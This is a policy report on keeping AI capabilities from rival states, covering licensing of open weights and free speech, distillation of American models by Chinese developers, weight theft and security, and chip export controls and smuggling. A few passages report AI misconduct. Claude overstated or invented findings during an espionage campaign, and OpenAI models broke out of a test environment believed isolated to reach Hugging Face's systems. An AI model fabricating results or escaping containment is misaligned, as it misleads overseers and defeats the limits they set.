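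The case for reviewing models before publication is stronger when the concern is misuse by anyone, including criminals at home. The Just Security article recommends judging each model by its dangers and limiting the riskiest, such as one that could help design a biological weapon, to vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues similarly want a model's openness to depend on its demonstrated safety. Neither approach sorts users by nationality, which would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. The Just Security article argues that such checks would destroy open access and that rivals could get around them through theft or intermediaries.

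Gomes also objects that restrictions without a supervised alternative push activity out of sight. People who lose access to a model may turn to informal copies or to providers outside Western regulation. His evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is evidence that employees get around workplace bans, but it is weak evidence of what people do when they lose access to open weights. The argument is also weak when applied to a rival military, whose use of a downloaded model is already invisible. It matters more for businesses and for countries without their own data centres. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips that run models, though he accepts that older chips without them would remain in use.

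### Free speech and weights

Developers could challenge a licensing requirement under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which officials decide in advance what someone may publish.

The closest precedent comes from the encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and in 1995 he sued. Four years later, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not adequately review their decisions.

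The appeals court withdrew that opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules, and a judge eventually dismissed the suit. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because a programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. The Bernstein majority also stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. A developer could answer that researchers learn a great deal from weights by studying them with software, and that scientists in the field share results by publishing them. Several people made a free-speech argument of this kind to NTIA.

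Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections either way. A scheme would avoid the main faults that the Bernstein panel found if Congress gave officials clear criteria and a short deadline, and gave developers a quick appeal to a judge. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which took effect at once and gave no specific details, would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge if it forbade publication.

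Cremean expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports. But the government might lose a free-speech case, because a judge could accept its view of a model's dangers and still reject its procedure for licensing publication.

### How official policy has changed

NTIA wrote its report because an October 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to study open weights. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that it had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

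When NTIA wrote its report, American developers led in open models. NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and worried that rivals would use them to avoid the cost of training their own. By September 2026, Chinese companies made most of the capable open models.

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, and his administration began to promote open weights. That August the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signalled that the United States opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The administration wanted other countries to adopt American open models.

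The administration's enthusiasm for open models did not extend to Chinese ones. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would almost certainly add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that American goods cannot be exported to without a licence. MacCarthy reports that some officials had also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American closed ones. The chipmaker Nvidia helped lead a campaign in defence of open weights. ComplexDiscovery reports that an industry letter attracted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. MacCarthy thinks the campaign helped keep open models out of the White House's voluntary review scheme.

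Beijing was meanwhile considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, according to Uren. It would face the same difficulty as Washington, because even if it stopped Chinese developers from publishing their next models, people abroad who had downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it.

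## Can a rival use, copy or steal a model that is kept closed?

Keeping a model closed gives its developer only partial control over who uses it. A Chinese espionage group has used a closed American model, and Chinese developers have trained their own models on the answers of other closed American models. Stealing a model's weights is harder than either of these but would give a rival much more.

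### Use by barred customers

Anthropic offers no commercial access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). But in November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses in networks and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The group broke into only a small number of its targets. Claude also overstated or invented some findings, so the operators had to check its work.

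A ban on customers in one country mostly stops those who obey it. A Chinese manufacturer may prefer a Chinese model to an American one it could lose at any moment, but intelligence services have money, patience and long experience in hiding their identity. The ban may have caused them some delay and trouble.

Anthropic probably gained more from running the model on its own computers than from the ban. It could see the requests, work out what the group was doing and cut off its access, though only after the attacks had begun. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, only the victims could have noticed the attacks. The group chose Claude anyway, which suggests that in 2025 it thought the American model was worth the risk of discovery.

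Barred companies can also benefit from ordinary use of a closed model. The Chinese developer MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write and refine its internal software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. Such a tool speeds up a rival's engineers even if they never train a model on its answers.

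### How distillation works

Distillation leaves the rival with a model of its own. The rival trains this model, called the student, on answers from another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions.

To copy an ability, a team writes prompts that exercise it, such as several thousand hard mathematics problems. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers, along with the reasoning that led to them if the model shows it. Then it throws out the bad answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a result or run the code.

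The team fine-tunes the student on the remaining examples. Given a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. It does this by reducing the sum of −log p over all the tokens in the teacher's answers, where p is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if p is 0.9 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01, so the student changes most where it would have answered differently. After enough examples, it starts to approach new problems the way the teacher does.

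A developer that distils its own model can train the new model on the original model's answers and on the probabilities it assigned to tokens it did not output. An outsider usually sees only the answers, so each one provides less information for training.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

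The training itself needed little computing power. If the examples averaged 3,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. One top chip from 2022 could do that in about four hours. The Diffusion Rule's threshold was 10^26 operations, about seven million times as many.

Discovering an ability takes far more computing and research than copying it from another model. Developers often teach a model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, and each try takes 10,000 tokens. It has to generate about 10 million tokens to get one correct solution. A stronger model that already solves half of such problems can supply a correct solution to copy in about 20,000 tokens,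 or 500 times fewer. The developer of that stronger model also had to pay for research that failed.

A rival can also train its model using a closed model's grades. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

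### What distillation leaves out

The student model has to be capable before distillation starts. The Shanghai team's 10,750 examples could improve Qwen only because someone had already used a great deal of computing power to train it.

A student model also learns mainly what its developer thought to ask the original model about. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such a model can appear equal if the usual tests cover the skills its developer distilled, and still be weaker at everything else.

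If a teacher model refuses to show an ability, the student model has no examples of it to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests but fell far behind the leading American models on a hacking test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test models, measured how far it could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

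Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples. The institutes turned off such safeguards on the American models, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers rarely see. But Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking skills, or had too few chips to develop them. The test results alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

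A later Chinese model makes it harder to rely on refusals. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee. Mythos Preview was an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Z.AI may have developed the ability itself, or the ability may have come from ordinary programming skills, some of them distilled. Either way, withholding dangerous answers seems to have delayed Z.AI by only a few months.

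A developer that only distils other developers' models has to wait for them to make each advance, and the Shanghai researchers warned about this dependence. It can surpass the teacher model by adding its own reinforcement learning, but then it has to pay for its own discoveries, as other developers do.

### What American developers have disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had done the same on a larger scale between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

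| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

Other American developers reported similar campaigns in February. OpenAI warned the House's China committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American companies, according to Taipei Times (2026). Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

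Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, since it competes with the companies it names and wants tighter controls on chips, but it has also published more evidence than the others. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

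The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1 percent of the total that Anthropic reported in February, but they still produced thirty times as many answers as the Shanghai team used. Anthropic could see the requests but not how much they contributed to each company's finished model.

### The September 2026 advisory

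On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to the company-by-company summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

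The agencies went further than the developers had. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy and thought that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The official Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed offer only weak support for that second claim. According to AsiaOne, they encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

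Parts of the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. But the list includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (February 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May), xAI's Grok 4 (July) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August), which all came out too late to help train the original R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out at the end of September 2025, well after the period the agencies give.

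DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, so the agencies may have used the two names for whole families of models, which would explain most of the list. In that case, the list would provide little evidence about the R1 that startled investors in January 2025, the version most people have in mind. The obvious American source for that version would have been o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, which the agencies do not list under DeepSeek.

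Their list for Moonshot is odd in a different way, because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use, so Moonshot hardly needed to extract anything restricted from it. The more serious accusation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If it did, it must have collected the data either before 12 June, when the Commerce Department's directive took Fable 5 offline everywhere, or between the model's return on 1 July and Kimi K3's release on 16 July. Either is possible, since fine-tuning takes much less time than the original training.

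The agencies also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data, though they do not estimate that value. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments.

They infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but those show how much effort the companies made, not how much they gained. Distilled text is a tiny share of the training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent. But developers use such text late in training, when a model learns to reason and to act as an agent. Good examples are scarce at that stage, so a small amount could matter a great deal.

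### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The best test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the American models' answers, which only its developer could do. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence and on claims from people with a stake in the result.

In July 2026 Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable for Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Five days later, China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge baseless and a double standard, and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu that month. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said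 they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The ministry also argued that the Americans ignored how quickly Chinese models follow American ones. That speed is weak evidence against distillation, because a company can start collecting answers from a new model soon after its release, as MiniMax did when it switched within 24 hours. The charge of a double standard is stronger, though it concerns whether distillation is theft rather than how well it works. American developers trained their own models partly on text whose authors had not agreed to it, and Johnson notes that the ownership of data in AI systems is a fraught question.

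According to AsiaOne, an American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But the article also cites two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, who said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Newer reports suggest that American developers' safeguards against distillation may be slowing Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes Chinese developers as squeezed by both the American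 companies' clampdown and new rules on chips.

The claim that the safeguards contributed to Z.AI's delay comes from one anonymous source. If that is right, Z.AI had been gaining more than a little from American models' answers. Yet in the same week it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times the size. A company that could only copy would have had trouble doing that. This fits the view that distillation speeds up Chinese developers who also make real advances of their own.

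Anthropic argues that much of China's rapid progress came from American models, so people are wrong to take it as proof that controls on chips have failed. Where the progress came from would matter to a government deciding whether the controls slow a rival's own research, but it makes little difference to one that wants to deny China the capability.

Anthropic adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so limits on chips restrict distillation too. That is probably true of a company training a model with trillions of weights and then running reinforcement learning on it, but it is less true of the small project in Shanghai.

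### Stealing the weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would have everything that distillation leaves out. It could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, use the abilities they had blocked, and run the model without the developer having any record of it. It would still need chips to run the model, and the stolen copy would fall behind as newer models came out.

RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, at level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and at level 3 criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A developer at level 4 can withstand a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, which RAND assumed would have about 100 skilled people, a year and $10 million. A developer at level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by one of the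 most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND did not think anyone could reach level 5 yet, and expected developers to need government help to do so.

Much of RAND's advice was to keep few copies of the weights and let few people access them. This is difficult for a company whose researchers work with the weights every day and whose customers want fast service from data centres around the world.

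In the best-known AI espionage case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Starting in 2022, he had copied hundreds of confidential files while pursuing business ventures in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and contained no model weights. Such secrets help a rival build its own systems and remain useful after any particular model is out of date.

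Model weights have also leaked. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on BitTorrent. Meta had shared the model fairly widely, so the leak is better evidence of the risk of giving many people the weights than of how well a closed model is protected.

A model's size gives its owner some protection, because a large model takes longer to copy and the owner has more time to notice the theft. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. Moving that much data would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. Storing the weights at half a byte each would halve both times.

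A slow connection is practical for computers that only a few researchers use, but computers that serve the public have to send out far more data. If a million customers each receive 100 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, the answers alone take up 3.2 gigabits a second. A terabyte could leave at that speed in about 42 minutes. So the developer also has to check that the outgoing data contains only answers, and keep the machines that hold the weights separate from those that face the internet. These measures don't stop an employee with physical access from carrying a drive out.

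It doesn't stop distillation either, because in distillation the rival wants the model's answers. Five billion tokens of text take up about 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth the size of the weights.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its models' weights, and that more than one person had to approve access to the weights. It designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states.

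Developers can also misjudge their own defences. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had found an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's working systems during a test in an environment the company had believed was isolated. Nobody stole weights, but intruders may also be able to get past a barrier that fails to contain a model, and models are making intrusion cheaper. They also cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an AI-run attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. No public model completed the attack at the time, and the centre found the attempts noisy and fairly easy to detect. Such attempts will probably become more effective and harder to detect.

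### Licences, detection and sanctions

Export licences cannot prevent the theft of model weights, although the Diffusion Rule would have required companies that stored weights abroad to protect them. The same requirement would make just as much sense for weights that never leave the United States, but an export rule is an odd way to impose it there.

A licence requirement could cover open sales of hosted access. American developers would then have a legal duty to refuse Chinese customers, which they now do as company policy. This would matter if a developer wanted to sell in China, but it would add little against customers who already lie about who they are. The government would also have to establish that access counts as an export. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," says Kevin Wolf, who once ran American export controls, as quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic’s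 Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access under export controls, and it covers negligent as well as deliberate conduct. Under such a law, cloud companies and resellers might have to check who their customers are.

Distillation is harder to control because the rival takes only text, much of it harmless. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against state-backed campaigns. Congress has turned to sanctions instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would require official assessments of attacks in which foreign adversaries extract technical features of closed American models, publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis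 to Deterrence*. The bill cleared committee 43 to 0 in April, according to IAPS' *AI Distillation Attacks*. In August a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill with a similar aim, described in the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026).

The Center for Data Innovation supports the House bill's purpose but objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of a developer's terms of service. Companies write and can change those terms, so a developer could widen the reach of American sanctions by revising them.

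Diplomatic concerns can also delay sanctions. In June 2026 the administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the additions (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Being listed may not deter distillation much. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, and according to the agencies, it went on to take billions of tokens from American models.

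The agencies advised developers to detect suspicious patterns, share their findings with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could spoil a rival's training data without alerting the rival. But if the developer wrongly suspected a legitimate customer, such as a hospital or an engineering firm, that customer could get worse answers without explanation and might act on them. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that don't degrade service for ordinary customers. Developers' own safeguards of this general kind reportedly helped delay GLM-5.5.

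## Can a rival train its own model, and do controls on chips slow it?

China already trains its own advanced models. Controls on chips probably slow this work, and Chinese developers openly complain of shortages, but the controls have large gaps. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

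### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but every chip has to be manufactured and shipped. The most advanced AI servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and need a data centre with plenty of power and cooling.

Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with these companies' cooperation can restrict the supply.

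Officials can also count chips and test them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has a tool for tracking where its chips are, and that the research centre CSET puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

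### What a shortage of chips limits

A chip shortage is unlikely to stop a country the size of China from training one large model. Twenty thousand of the best chips from 2022, running at 40 percent of full speed, could do 10^26 operations in just under five months, and China has the equivalent of roughly two million of those chips. The shortage matters because developers want to use their chips for several things at once.

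Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. It uses 60,000 to answer customers' requests, 25,000 for experiments and 15,000 to train its next model. If demand doubles, serving everyone would take 120,000 chips, more than the company owns. An American company could buy more, but a Chinese company that can't must turn customers away, slow the service or take chips from its researchers, who then test fewer ideas for the next model.

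Chinese developers also say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies put enormous computing power into research while his team used most of its own to meet demand. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model says the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computation to train it. Developers can use a shortage to excuse a weaker model, but they also have reason not to publicize a shortage, because they want to attract customers and investors.

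Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, points out that American companies make almost all the chips that can run Kimi K3. Because he doubts that the United States can fully stop distillation, he would restrict computing power to make it harder for Chinese companies to do the rest of the training and serve their models around the world.

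### The rules on selling chips

The United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022 and normally refused to grant them. It tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia designed weaker chips, such as the H20, to stay below them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

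In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on selling China a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, and others up to about that level. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews license applications case by case. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

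BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for anything more powerful. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also presumes refusal when the chips would reach China from a third country. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed the sales. One reason may be that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences are available, as Hart reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026).

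### The rule on renting them

Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023, as BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign owners until November 2026, when a BIS interim rule restricted rentals that provide "significant" computing power.

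Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Even at 10^15 operations a second each, 760 chips would need more than four years to do 10^26 operations. The rule therefore allows small rentals but not enough computing power in one place to train a very large model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule just by splitting its chips between linked buildings.

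BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling, though it exempts many American companies operating there. Data centres that were already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused related loans. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell how much computing power Chinese developers will lose. Nanos and colleagues also note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

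### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers usually need a buyer outside China that can order chips without attracting attention. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traces likely routes through Southeast Asia and university purchases. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China.

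Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of the computing power in China.

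Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates this figure in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all. Epoch lowers that total to allow for errors in the allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese black-market dealers by the number of chips each one probably sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

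One large case, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, has also become less certain. Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the missing H100-equivalents because Nvidia could not find some 50,000 of its chips in an audit. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch had already allowed for the possibility that none of these chips went to China, so the news should lower its estimate only modestly.

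Trade records suggest that smuggling continued in 2026. Juniewicz found, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. They infer that many of the servers contained AI chips because the average price was roughly $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. In all, they believe that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips.

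Smuggled chips matter more to China than Nvidia suggests when it calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", a remark reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The phrase could fairly describe smuggling's share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, since Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power.

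### How many chips Chinese companies rent abroad

Megaspeed's main business was legal. It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, put many of them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Until November 2026, the rules generally allowed this if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents also describe Moonshot renting banned servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

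Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies can access remotely vary widely. They had remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which cites the South China Morning Post. That forecast predates the November rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper figure is an estimate of all the capacity American cloud companies have left after serving American AI developers, so it is a ceiling rather than a likely value. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, though doing so would narrow the range.

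### Two forecasts for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two policies by the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies, including rented chips. Under the transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington clamps down on smuggling and rental and withdraws the licences for H200 chips.

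| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same under both policies, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with about 40 percent less computing power in 2027. In 2030 it would leave them with about 70 percent less if Chinese production grows slowly and 40 percent less if it grows quickly.

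Chinese production matters most under strict enforcement because Chinese companies would then have few other sources of new chips. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so its factories use older ones, which need more steps to print the same pattern and tend to produce more defective chips. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips require. Rhodium's slow case assumes that these problems persist, while its fast case assumes that Chinese manufacturers largely overcome them.

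The evidence is mixed on whether China can make enough AI chips of its own. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, when suppliers legally delivered about a million Nvidia chips to China, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly planning a single data centre with 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips, Hart writes. This suggests much higher output, but the plan doesn't show that Huawei can deliver the chips. China has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres running on 80 percent domestic chips. James (2026) warns in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that local factories may not be able to supply the network by 2028.

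### Buying time or speeding up a rival

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, think the next few years matter far more than the ones after. AI already helps developers build better AI, and if it takes over most of this work, progress could speed up sharply. The AI systems doing this research would run on chips, so a country with twelve times the computing power could run many more of them. Supporters also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too.

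On this view, a twelvefold lead in 2027 is valuable even if it shrinks to fivefold by 2030. Rhodium's 2027 figures also depend less on guesses about Chinese factories. But a lead in chips helps only as far as more computing power produces better research. If real-world experiments or a lack of good ideas hold researchers back, the gain in progress could be much smaller than the lead in chips.

Opponents such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect AI to keep developing more gradually. They argue that controls push Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the income and experience to improve its chips. The United States, they say, loses sales and the influence that comes from China's dependence on American chips. Nvidia, like Anthropic, has money at stake, since it wants to sell chips to China.

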